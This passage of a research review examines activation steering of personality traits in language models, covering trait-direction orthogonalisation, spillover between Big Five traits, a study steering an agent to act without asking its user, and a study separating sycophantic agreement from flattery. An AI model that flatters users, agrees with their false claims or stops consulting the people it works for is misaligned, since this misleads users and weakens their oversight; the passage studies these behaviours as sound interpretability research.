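The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the earlier study, the cosines between the trait directions ranged from −0.55 to 0.68. The cosine between openness and neuroticism was about −0.48, so steering toward openness also meant steering partly away from neuroticism.

Let o and n be these two directions, each with a length of one. The simplest way to make them orthogonal is to keep o and correct n:

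1. Measure how much of n lies along o. This is the dot product, n · o = −0.48.
2. Subtract that part from n, which gives n + 0.48o.
3. Divide by the length of the result, √(1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.88, to restore a length of one.

The dot product of the new direction with o is (−0.48 + 0.48) / 0.88 = 0. With five traits, the Gram–Schmidt procedure goes through the directions in order and removes from each one the parts that lie along earlier ones. The first direction does not change and later ones can change a lot, so the result depends on the order.

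In Llama, steering toward conscientiousness with this version lowered it by 3.00 points, and steering toward extraversion lowered it by 3.13. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the traits. A simpler possibility is that the QR decomposition they used reversed the directions, since it can return a direction with either sign.

Symmetric orthogonalisation, the method behind the orthogonal results above, adjusts all the trait directions together, without giving any trait priority, and changes them as little as possible. If openness and neuroticism were the only two traits, the angle between them would shrink from about 119 to 90 degrees, and each direction would turn by about 14 degrees.

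Two milder versions changed only pairs of directions whose cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5, with one removing all of the overlap and the other removing half. The remaining version, "soft whitening", was supposed to leave some overlap, but the overlap measured in Llama was practically zero. Its directions must therefore have been almost the same as the symmetric ones, so it in effect repeated that experiment. The two sets of Llama scores differ by up to 0.25 points, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. Openness's effect on neuroticism shrank by more than that, from −3.5 to −3.0, so orthogonalisation may have helped a little, but most of the spillover remained.

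### Why orthogonal directions still had side effects

Researchers steer toward openness by adding only the openness direction. Making this direction orthogonal to the neuroticism direction removes any part the two share, but the neuroticism score may depend on features of the text that the neuroticism direction doesn't capture.

Two orthogonal directions can also have a component in common. Suppose that the texts high in openness were more imaginative and more cheerful, while those high in agreeableness were kinder and more cheerful. If we write each direction as (imagination, kindness, cheerfulness), they might be:

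openness = (0.71, 0, 0.71)
agreeableness = (0, 0.71, 0.71)

Their cosine is 0.5. Symmetric orthogonalisation turns them into:

openness′ = (0.79, −0.21, 0.58)
agreeableness′ = (−0.21, 0.79, 0.58)

The cosine is now zero because the negative numbers for imagination and kindness cancel the shared cheerfulness in the dot product, but both directions still make the model more cheerful. Five orthogonal directions could each have a cosine of up to 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the same cheerful direction. To remove cheerfulness, researchers would have to find its direction and subtract that component from all five, which would narrow the meaning of extraversion if good cheer is part of it.

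The scoring makes this problem worse. The judge's instructions in the earlier study, whose evaluation the later one follows, listed "positive affect" as a sign of extraversion and "negative affect" as a sign of neuroticism. More cheerful text should therefore raise one score and lower the other, even if the judge follows those instructions perfectly.

Another problem is that the researchers seem to have asked only the questions about the trait they were steering, then scored those answers for all five traits. The decimals in the tables suggest this. The standard 44-item Big Five Inventory has 10 questions on openness, and the effects of steering openness are all multiples of one tenth. The inventory has nine questions each on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and the effects of steering those traits fit multiples of one ninth. It has eight each on extraversion and neuroticism, where the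 effects fit multiples of one eighth. An answer about trying new painting styles gives little evidence of anxiety, so the judge may have relied on the answer's general tone.

This could also explain why the effects differ so much by direction. Steering openness changed neuroticism by −3.00, while steering neuroticism changed openness by only −1.38. Openness may influence neuroticism more than neuroticism influences openness, but the two figures probably also come from answers to different questions.

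Still, judge error doesn't explain all of the spillover. In one example from the earlier study, Llama was steered away from conscientiousness and asked how it would approach a test essay. It wrote that it hated essays, would probably fail and couldn't think straight. Most readers would call that anxious as well as careless. The model's later layers may connect carelessness with anxiety, because a character who neglects an essay has a reason to worry about failing it. Orthogonalisation doesn't remove this kind of downstream effect.

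Steering strength also matters. Many effects were above 3 points out of a maximum of 4, so the target trait and its side effects were both close to the limit. Weaker steering might have changed openness well before neuroticism. Testing several strengths would show whether this happens, and steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the pattern comes from general damage to the model.

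### Fluency fell, but the cause is unclear

Bhandari and colleagues found that orthogonalisation left steering about as strong as before but made the text less fluent. When Llama was steered toward openness, its fluency fell from 5.0 out of 5 in the earlier study to about 4.4 with the fully orthogonal directions. When it was steered away from openness, fluency fell from 3.8 to about 2.8. The overall drop was largest for extraversion, from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering toward the trait and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering away. The researchers conclude that the traits share components that the model needs to write fluently.

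But the earlier study isn't a clean baseline, because it had already removed the overlap between directions whose cosine was above 0.5. One of the milder versions in the later study follows the same rule, so it should have matched the earlier fluency scores if orthogonalisation alone caused the drop. However, its scores for openness were also about 4.4 and 2.8, so something else probably differed between the two studies.

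They also disagree about steering strength. The earlier study reported that strict orthogonality made steering much weaker, while the later one found little change.

### Studies disagree about the geometry

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes a very different geometry. It compares the Big Five, the Myers-Briggs types and an ad hoc list of traits in three model families using effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors amounts to. Five orthogonal vectors of equal length have an effective rank of five, or 100%. The Big Five and Myers-Briggs directions reached 97–99%, and the ad hoc list reached 85%.

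The Big Five directions in the workshop study were therefore nearly orthogonal from the start, whereas those that Bhandari and colleagues built overlapped a lot. The behavioural results were still consistent across the studies. In the workshop study, removing the remaining overlap with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation barely changed behaviour.

This is weak evidence about the Big Five, because correcting directions that are already nearly orthogonal hardly changes them. The result is more informative about the ad hoc list, which had more overlap to remove. The experiment by Bhandari and colleagues is a stronger test of orthogonalisation because it started with large cosines between the trait directions.

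The workshop study attributes the independence of its directions to how the psychologists designed the frameworks, but that can't be the whole explanation, since both studies used the Big Five. How researchers extract the directions also matters. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Llama 3.3 70B played 406 fictional characters, and the researchers compared two ways of finding trait directions in its activations. Linear regression, which finds the direction that best predicts a trait score, gave nearly orthogonal directions. The directions along which the activations varied most tended to align across traits. Five orthogonal directions in one study and five overlapping ones in another may therefore reflect the extraction method more than the traits.

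Averaging cosines can also make directions look more independent than they are, because positive and negative values cancel. *Persona Non Grata* reports a mean cosine between Big Five directions of about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. If those means include signs, they could be small even when individual overlaps are large. In the earlier table from Bhandari and colleagues, the mean signed cosine is only 0.01, but the mean absolute cosine is 0.39.

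*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether trait directions are independent. It extracts a direction for each combination of traits and measures how much of that direction the single-trait directions explain, rather than assuming independence.

### Evidence that traits can change separately

Feng and colleagues report much smaller side effects. They steered a model toward "nervous" and scored its answers for both nervousness and carelessness on a scale from 0 to 100. At the highest strength, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. The rise in carelessness was 15.4 points, or 18% of the 83.8-point rise in nervousness. Carelessness could have risen much further, since steering toward "careless" raised its score to 83.8 at half that strength.

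In a second test, steering toward "outgoing" stayed at a fixed strength while the strength of "compassionate" varied. Each extra unit of steering toward "compassionate" raised agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6, a ratio of about 8.8 to 1. However, agreeableness was already at 91.0 without any steering toward "compassionate", so it had little room to rise.

Feng and colleagues describe their directions as "approximately orthogonal", but the directions for "calm" and "dependable" had a cosine of 0.75, and those for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. Steering with these overlapping directions had a modest side effect, while steering with orthogonal directions in the other study had large ones. The angle between two trait directions is therefore a poor guide to how much steering one trait will change the other.

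The 18% figure covers only one pair, so it doesn't show how large the worst side effect would be. Feng and colleagues checked their judge against three human experts, whose average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.91. But the experts rated each answer for the trait it was meant to show, so the correlation doesn't show whether the judge can accurately score carelessness in an answer that is mainly nervous.

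Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to prevent interference while building the directions. They trained a classifier to distinguish texts high in one trait from texts low in it, and used its weights as that trait's direction. They then trained the next trait's classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered along the first direction at random strengths. The random steering makes the first direction an unreliable predictor of the second trait, so the new classifier learns to rely less on it. Unlike orthogonalisation, this method accounts for how the model's later layers respond to steering along the first direction.

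Hoppe and colleagues tested the method by steering Llama-3-8B toward high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism while trying to keep the other two traits neutral. The model came close to this profile. The combination is difficult because steering toward extraversion in the Bhandari experiment lowered neuroticism and raised agreeableness. However, the answers were at most 20 tokens long, so the test is weak evidence about longer conversations.

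Reaching a profile also doesn't require directions that are free of side effects. Suppose that steering toward extraversion lowers neuroticism by half as much as it raises extraversion, and that steering toward neuroticism has the same effect in reverse. With strengths x and y, the changes are:

extraversion = x − 0.5y
neuroticism = y − 0.5x

Setting x and y to 2 raises both traits by 1. The side effects still occur, but they cancel. Hoppe and colleagues tuned the strengths to match the profile, so some of their success may come from this cancellation. If the effects add up predictably, researchers who know the full matrix of effects may be able to change one trait alone by steering several directions at once.

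Fine-tuning provides further evidence that the traits can be separated. Researchers trained ten low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights) for Llama-3.1-8B, each to raise or lower one Big Five trait. Every adapter changed its own trait more than any other, but the adapters also had side effects. The training instructions included a request to leave the other four traits unchanged, a constraint that a difference of means lacks.

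### Why the amount of spillover differs

The choice of traits doesn't explain the gap, because Bhandari and colleagues tested close counterparts of both pairs that Feng and colleagues used. This table shows the side effect as a percentage of the target effect. The results from Bhandari and colleagues are for the orthogonal directions in Llama. For the first pair, Feng and colleagues measured carelessness, the opposite of conscientiousness.

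| Steered trait | Other trait | Feng and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | 18% | 77% |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | 11% | 66% |

A trait that resists steering in one study can shift in another. Sheta found in *Not Neurotic Enough!* that agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably in small Llama models, while neuroticism resisted steering in both directions. But Bhandari and colleagues changed neuroticism by more than 3 points in the Llama model they steered.

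Differences in method could matter more. Feng and colleagues prompted the model to show or avoid a trait while answering the same questions, which keeps the subject matter similar. Bhandari and colleagues used existing texts labelled high or low in each trait. Those texts may also differ in mood, and a difference of means would include that difference.

Feng and colleagues compared steered answers with unsteered ones, while Bhandari and colleagues compared answers steered up with answers steered down. For four of the five traits, steering down moves the model toward the less desirable end and tends to make it less fluent. A judge could read rambling, unhappy text as low in several desirable traits, which would increase every effect in the matrix.

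The labels also vary in breadth. "Careless" is narrower than low conscientiousness, and "nervous" is narrower than neuroticism, whose rubric includes moodiness and negative affect in general. An overall change in mood can influence the score in fewer ways when the rubric is narrow.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same judge score the steered answers from both studies with both sets of rubrics. If the gap disappeared, scoring would be the main cause. If it remained, they could swap the steering directions while keeping the model, questions and steering strengths the same.

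### Does the spillover look human?

Blas and colleagues tested whether steering reproduces the correlations between traits found in people. They built trait directions for 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using statements such as "I like to see the best in others." They steered up and down along each direction at ten strengths, from zero to the one with the strongest effect, and measured all five traits.

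The Big Two model predicts the sign of the correlation between four pairs of traits. The researchers counted a pair as a match only if the correlation had the predicted sign whichever trait they steered, and whether they steered it up or down. They excluded correlations where the scores didn't change roughly linearly.

| Pair of traits | Prediction | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
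| Extraversion and openness | Rise together | 4 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise together | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Move in opposite directions | 9 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Move in opposite directions | 1 |

Overall, 24 of the 52 cases (46.15%) matched, and no model matched all four predictions. However, the test was strict. If four independent coin tosses decided the signs in each case, only about 6% would match. The models seem to have learned part of the human pattern, mainly the links involving agreeableness.

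Blas and colleagues also report "leakage" of 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B. They calculate it from correlations, which measure how consistently two scores change together, although they interpret it as how far the other traits move for each unit of movement in the target. The correlation would be 1 even if extraversion rose by only 0.1 points while openness rose by 3, as long as the two rose in proportion. Leakage therefore can't be compared with the percentages in the table above.

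The orthogonal directions that Bhandari and colleagues tested produce all four predicted signs in both models. But a general tendency toward desirable traits would produce the same signs, so the signs alone don't support the Big Two. If the two groups were real, steering a trait should also affect the other traits in its group more than those in the other group. With changes in the desirable direction counted as positive, the average effect in Llama was 2.62 points within groups and 1.64 between them, as the Big Two would predict. In Ministral, it was 1.61 within groups and 1.83 between them, which fits a single general tendency better.

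The two studies disagree even about closely related models. Bhandari and colleagues found some of their strongest effects between neuroticism and agreeableness in Llama-3-8B, with the predicted sign in both directions. In the study by Blas and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B did not show the predicted sign in both directions. How closely the spillover resembles the human pattern may depend on the steering directions and the scoring as well as the model.

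If the spillover resembled the correlations between traits in people, the labels would probably mean roughly the same thing in the model as they do in people. Psychologists treat agreeableness and conscientiousness as separate traits even though they are correlated, and the same standard should apply to a model, so the spillover would not be a reason to call a label impure. But a human-like pattern could also come from the judge, which may have picked up the stereotype that kind people are organised from human writing and may score answers accordingly. Campbell and Fiske had a similar worry about classmates' ratings. Researchers could test for this by measuring behaviour directly, for example by counting missed steps in a task instead of having a judge rate how conscientious an answer sounds.

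If spillover departs from the human pattern in different ways across models, as it does for extraversion and openness, the cause may be each model's training or the particular steering direction found for it. If nearly every model departs in the same way, the trait label may cover something different in language models than in people, or the shared method may have introduced the same error each time.

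The link between neuroticism and conscientiousness is the best candidate for such a departure, since only one of the 13 models showed it as predicted. Statements about being careful, such as checking everything twice, may also express worry, so the conscientiousness direction might include a fear of mistakes along with diligence. Researchers could check this by rebuilding the direction from statements about calm, orderly people. If steering with the new direction lowered neuroticism, then the original direction had mixed diligence with worry, and its unusual spillover would not be evidence against the trait itself.

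## Can several labels turn out to name one disposition?

Steering could reveal both labels that cover several things and jangle errors, where two labels name one thing. If "autonomy" and "persistence" name the same disposition, steering toward either should change the same behaviours in the same proportions. Yap drew a conclusion of this kind in a March 2026 study of a language model acting as an agent, subtitled "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits".

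### Five labels for an agent

The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token. Yap defined five traits by listing three sub-behaviours for each, and scored them by counting what the agent did:

| Trait | Definition | Score for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Decides independently, initiates action, avoids asking permission | 1 if the model never asks the user, otherwise 0 |
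| Tool-use eagerness | Reaches for tools, gathers information, uses varied tools | Number of tool calls other than requests to the user |
| Persistence | Retries, varies its strategy, is reluctant to escalate | Number of turns |
| Risk calibration | Tries novel approaches, expands the task, tolerates uncertainty | Share of tool calls that run code or write files |
| Deference | Follows instructions literally, avoids challenging the user, holds back suggestions | 1 if the model asks the user at least once, otherwise 0 |

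To build the directions, Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it. A sparse autoencoder turned the model's activations on these prompts into features. Yap then trained a linear probe to predict from these features which kind of prompt the model had read, and used the autoencoder's decoder to convert the probe's weights into a direction in the residual stream. For each trait, Yap used the layer where the features best separated the two kinds of prompt.

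The agent then worked through 50 scenarios in coding, research, communication and data analysis, with prepared replies from its tools. It did so once unsteered and under 35 kinds of steering, which makes 1,800 runs. These are the effects at a steering strength of 2, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with the specificity ratio for each direction:

| Steered toward | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Risk | Persistence | Specificity ratio |
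|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Deference | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.52 | 0.40 |
| Risk | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.49 | 0.31 |

The ratio for persistence, for example, is 0.52 / 1.29 = 0.40. No ratio exceeds 1. The shared scoring rule for autonomy and deference guarantees this for those two traits, but merging their columns wouldn't raise any ratio above 1 either. Three of the ratios are only slightly below 1. With 50 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval around an effect of 1.01 ran from 0.60 to 1.43, so 0.94 and 1.00 are effectively tied. Only the persistence and risk directions clearly changed another score more than their own.

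Yap concluded that all five directions mainly change one disposition, which is whether the model acts by itself or turns to the user. In another experiment, steering toward autonomy had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, which suggests that the model decides whether to ask or act while it reads the prompt. This seems to fit the idea of a single decision, but Yap tested only the autonomy direction this way, so the result doesn't show that the other four directions affect the same decision.

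### The general factor of personality

Yap compares the agency axis to the general factor of personality. People's scores on the Big Five are correlated, and factor analysis can sometimes extract one broad factor from them. People who score high on this factor tend toward the desirable end of every trait. The psychologist Janek Musek called it the "Big One" in 2007. Psychologists disagree about whether it is a real disposition or a result of people describing themselves favourably on every question.

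The comparison supports a weaker claim than the one in the study's subtitle. A general factor accounts for only part of what the five traits have in common, so someone with an average score on it can still be sociable and careless. If agency were like this, the five labels would share a factor but still name different things.

A general factor also depends on the tests that go into it. If a test battery includes the same subtest twice, once scored backwards, the two will correlate perfectly, and the general factor will look stronger than it is. Autonomy and deference are related this way in Yap's study. Yap leaves open whether the axis reflects how the model works or how the scores were made, since all five scores come from the record of tool calls and turns.

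### What counts as autonomy

A model that stops using tools never asks the user, so it gets a perfect autonomy score. To see how much this matters, we need to know how many runs fell into each category. Yap doesn't report how many runs avoided asking, but the effect sizes reveal it, because the standard deviation of a score that is always 0 or 1 depends only on its average. If a share p of the unsteered runs never ask, and steering raises this share to 1, then

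d = √(2(1 − p) / p)

With p = 27/50, this gives 1.30, or 1.29 after the usual correction for sample size. So 1.29 is the largest effect the autonomy score allows, and the persistence and risk directions both reached it by ending requests to the user in all 50 runs. The same starting point reproduces the other three values in the column. Combining these counts with the percentages of runs that contained no tool calls gives:

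| Steered toward | Never asked the user | Used no tools at all | Used tools without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| Autonomy | 46 | 15 | 31 |
| Tool use | 42 | 29 | 13 |
| Deference | 39 | 23 | 16 |
| Persistence | 50 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Risk | 50 | Not reported | Unknown |

Even without steering, most of the runs that counted as autonomous contained no tool calls. Such a run could be a direct answer, a question to the user in ordinary text, or nonsense. Yap takes it as a sign of incoherence when a high share of runs contain no tool calls.

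Steering toward autonomy made the model act more. Runs in which it used tools without asking rose from 8 to 31, while runs without tools became slightly rarer. Steering toward tool use added 15 "autonomous" runs, but 10 of the 15 came from an increase in runs without tools, so its effect of 0.68 on autonomy is mostly due to inactivity.

The two largest autonomy effects came from directions that Yap classes as failures. As steering toward persistence or risk got stronger, the model asked the user less but didn't take other actions instead. Yap reports that the model made no tool calls in 70% of runs with the risk direction, but doesn't give the steering strength. The appendix breaks down results by strength only for the other three traits, so we can't tell how many of the 50 runs behind each 1.29 effect were inactive. Some were active, because the matrix shows slightly more tool calls than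 without steering, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. The runs also became shorter by about half a standard deviation, and a model that stops early without asking the user isn't showing much agency.

Yap also calls the risk direction "causally inert", which doesn't fit the matrix. The direction may not have made the model bolder, but it ended all requests to the user.

General damage could explain these two rows. Yap didn't steer along random directions, so we don't know whether any sufficiently large push would stop this model from asking questions. The risk direction is also more than twice as long as the autonomy direction, so at a strength of 2 it pushes more than twice as hard as the autonomy direction would. But length can't be the whole explanation. Steering toward tool use at a strength of 3 was a longer push than steering toward autonomy at a strength of 5, one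 layer later. Yet the model still used tools in 74% of runs when steered toward tool use and in none when steered toward autonomy.

### The separately counted scores

Autonomy and deference overlap, but Yap replies that the scores for tool use and risk, which were counted separately, follow the same pattern. All five directions raised both scores.

The five positive effects in the risk column are weaker evidence of a single disposition than they seem. The unsteered model made 67 tool calls, of which 52 were requests to the user and 15 were web searches. It never ran code or wrote a file, so its risk score was zero and could only rise. Any steering that occasionally led the model to try another tool would have raised it.

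The tool-use score provides better evidence because it had some room to fall. Steering toward autonomy raised it by 1.00, and steering toward deference raised it by 0.75. Steering toward tool use also raised it, as the label would suggest, but the effects of the persistence and risk directions were too small to distinguish from chance. These results therefore support a shared effect for the autonomy, deference and tool-use labels.

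Some of the shared effects come from how the traits were defined. Autonomy includes avoiding asking permission, and persistence includes reluctance to escalate, so a steering direction that faithfully captures either definition should reduce requests to the user. Counting this reduction as an off-target effect of persistence overstates how surprising the overlap between the two labels is.

Deference has the opposite problem. Its definition covers literal obedience and not challenging the user, but its score counts requests for help. A model that simply obeys may ask for help less often. Steering toward deference lowered the deference score, but it may still have made the model more deferential, and the score may have measured something else.

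### Asking and acting can both rise

If asking and acting were two ends of one axis, steering that increased one should reduce the other. In the appendix, steering toward autonomy at a strength of 1 was followed by more of both. The average number of requests to the user rose from 1.04 to 1.46, though this could be chance (p = 0.21), and the average number of other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 0.88. Runs without any tool calls fell from 19 to 11, so the model may have become more willing to use tools of every kind, including the one for asking the user.

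The persistence and risk directions, by contrast, eliminated asking with no clear increase in acting. The agent can therefore do neither, which a single act-or-ask axis cannot represent. At least two things seem to vary: whether the model uses its tools, and whether it consults the user when it does.

The rows of the matrix also fall into two groups. If we leave out the deference column and treat each row as a vector, the rows for autonomy, tool use and deference have cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with one another, and the rows for persistence and risk have a cosine above 0.99. Between the groups, the cosines are only 0.62 to 0.79. If a single axis explained all the effects, every pair of rows would be close to proportional.

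Even within the first group, the directions led to different actions:

| Condition | Asks the user | Searches the web | Runs code | Reads or writes files | Total tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy, strength 2 | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% | 111 |
| Tool use, strength 3 | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% | 213 |
| Deference, strength 2, while reading the prompt | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% | 87 |

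The conditions differ in strength and timing, which may explain some of the variation. But a tendency to run code and a tendency to search the web are different enough that treating "autonomy" and "tool use" as synonyms would lose information. Whether the labels fit these tendencies is less clear. The definition of tool-use eagerness includes using varied tools, yet its direction produced almost only searches, while the autonomy direction produced a more even mix.

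The evidence best supports the reading that three of the five directions make this model more likely to act and less likely to ask, and that each also affects how it acts. To find out whether the persistence and risk labels belong with these three, researchers would need scores that don't depend on whether the model asks, such as whether it retries after an error.

### Orthogonal directions, similar behaviour

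Yap's directions hardly overlap, although they have similar effects. The largest cosine between any two is 0.086, for autonomy and risk. Yap infers that there is no single agency direction in the activations, and that steering along several distinct directions leads to the same behaviour.

Yap notes that most of these cosines are hard to interpret because the directions come from different layers. Deference comes from layer 15, autonomy from layer 22 and persistence from layer 23. Only tool use and risk share a layer, 21, so only one of the ten comparisons is meaningful. The cosine between those two directions is −0.065.

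A steering vector's effect changes as it passes through the layers, so two vectors from different layers can be orthogonal and still have the same effect on the output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. The vectors for most layers produced similar shifts at the last layer. But when the researchers traced one vector's effect forward, it soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for later layers.

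But orthogonal directions aren't always interchangeable. The same researchers trained two new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the original vector, and neither performed as well.

Even within one layer, a small cosine leaves room for a shared component. Suppose that two trait directions, each with a length of one, both contain 0.3 of the same agency direction g, and that the rest of each is unrelated to the rest of the other:

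v₁ = 0.3g + 0.95r₁
v₂ = 0.3g + 0.95r₂

Their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, about the same as the largest cosine in Yap's study. If the model responds strongly to g and hardly at all to r₁ and r₂, the two directions will have nearly the same effect. Some of what researchers add does seem to have little effect on models. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a random orthogonal vector to directions for formality, politeness and sentiment changed their effect by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average.

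The directions might instead have nothing in common inside the model and only affect the score in the same way. A person might not phone a helpline because she is confident, because she is in a hurry or because her phone is broken. These cases would look the same in a survey that recorded only calls. Similarly, one direction might make the agent confident while another disrupts its ability to format a request.

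Telling the two possibilities apart requires looking inside the model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) studied directions that control whether a model refuses harmful requests, and found that removing one direction changed how strongly an orthogonal one appeared in later layers. It therefore proposes a stricter standard than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer examined. The paper also tests refusal directions chosen to meet this standard, so researchers needn't assume that one behaviour has one internal cause.

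Researchers could run a similar check in the agency study by steering toward tool use at layer 21 and measuring how far the activations at layer 22 move along the autonomy direction. A large movement would suggest that the two directions feed into a common feature. If the activations barely moved along the autonomy direction but the model still stopped asking, the two directions would probably affect behaviour through separate mechanisms.

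Two directions with the same label can also be unaligned. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models toward written reasoning that reflects what influenced their answers. In Gemma-3 12B, most vectors built from different question sets had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but one built at layer 3 aligned with none of the others and still worked on a question set it wasn't built from. Raj treats the cosine between two directions and the effect of steering one behaviour on another as separate measurements.

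### Labels whose directions nearly coincide

The directions for two labels are sometimes so close that they look like duplicates. Whether a cosine of 0.6 counts as close depends on how well two directions built for the same label agree. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) made this comparison in a speech model by building emotion directions from two separate groups of speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and "angry" from one group had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise" from the other. The two "happy" directions had a cosine of 0.60, and "happy" had a cosine of 0.59 with "surprise". For "sad", the cosine between the two directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion.

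Steering produced the intended emotion when that emotion's margin was wide, but not when it was narrow. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when the two directions came from different speakers, so the speakers' voices had made different emotions look more alike.

A much larger set of labels passes a similar test. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts, including honesty, conscientiousness and obedience to shutdown. They paired each concept with an opposite, had two language models write matching stories in which a character showed one or the other, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of stories.

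In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth (as opposed to coldness) had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the vector for empathy (as opposed to indifference), 0.887 with the one for emotional availability, and 0.850 with the one for care. Its median cosine similarity with all the other concepts was 0.163.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether neighbouring concepts were duplicates by splitting each concept's stories in half and building a vector from each half. For a typical concept, the two vectors were about 6 degrees apart, while the vectors for warmth and empathy are about 19 degrees apart. In all three models, every concept's distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so the researchers concluded that even close neighbours are distinguishable.

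This rules out that the vectors for warmth and empathy differ only because of the sample of stories, but it doesn't show that the model has two dispositions. With enough stories, any consistent difference in how the generators wrote about two labels will produce a reliable difference between the vectors. "Correct code" and "code without errors", both among the 1,036 concepts, also pass the test, though few people would consider them different properties.

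Changing the generator that writes the stories affects a concept's vector more than the split-half figures suggest. Vectors for the same concept built from different generators' stories had a median cosine of 0.870 in Qwen3-8B, or an angle of about 30 degrees. Warmth and empathy are therefore closer together than a typical concept's vectors from two generators. But the median covers all concepts, and warmth may be more stable than most. A fairer test would follow the speech study and compare warmth from one generator with both empathy and warmth from the other.

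The steering results don't settle the question either. Scherbakov and colleagues scored each steered answer for relevance, fluency and the concept they were steering toward, but not for neighbouring concepts. Steering toward warmth might raise empathy just as much. It might also raise many other virtues, since the largest factor shared by the vectors separates good qualities from bad ones.

Researchers could score empathy and warmth in situations where a character can show one without the other. A nurse may understand why a patient is frightened but remain brisk, while a cheerful host may not notice that a guest is upset. If steering toward empathy produces more characters like the nurse, and steering toward warmth produces more like the host, the labels name different dispositions even though their vectors are nearly the same. If both produce the same mixture of kindness and understanding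 at matched strengths, the second label is probably redundant.

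## Can one label be split into parts that steer separately?

"Sycophancy" may name several dispositions, just as "warmth" and "empathy" may both name the same one. The best evidence that "sycophancy" names several would be two steering directions that each change a different behaviour under the label without affecting the other behaviour.

A double dissociation, in which one direction moves only the first score and another moves only the second, is stronger evidence than spillover that a label names a blend. Careless contrasts, general damage and a halo effect in the judge model all tend to make scores move together, so they don't readily explain this pattern. If both behaviours belong under the label, it covers at least two factors that researchers can control separately. Any double dissociation requires that neither score starts too close to its minimum or maximum to change.

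### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such a split. They gave models arithmetic problems and simple factual questions in which the user first states a belief, for example that 18 − 12 is 5. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer, the two kinds of agreement are:

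sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y*
genuine agreement: y = c and c = y*

Sycophantic praise is an exaggerated compliment to the user, such as "You are brilliant", given whether or not the answer is right. The researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor so that such praise for a simple subtraction would be clearly undeserved.

A model may repeat a false claim just because it can't answer the question correctly. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model got right in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user made no claim, and for which it clearly preferred the correct answer to any other.

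The direction for each behaviour was a difference of mean activations at the end of the response. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity 0.99), almost orthogonal by layer 25 (0.07), and partly realigned after that. The praise direction was close to orthogonal to both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

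The steering experiments used three of the five models. At each layer, the researchers calculated

selectivity = |target effect| / max(1 point, largest |side effect|)

with effects in percentage points. This is the specificity ratio with a floor of one point in the denominator, so that a tiny side effect can't produce a huge ratio. They counted a layer as selective if the target effect was at least 3 points and selectivity was at least 3. The effects in this table are averages over layers:

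| Model | Steered behaviour | Target effect | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
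| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

### One tendency to agree could look like two

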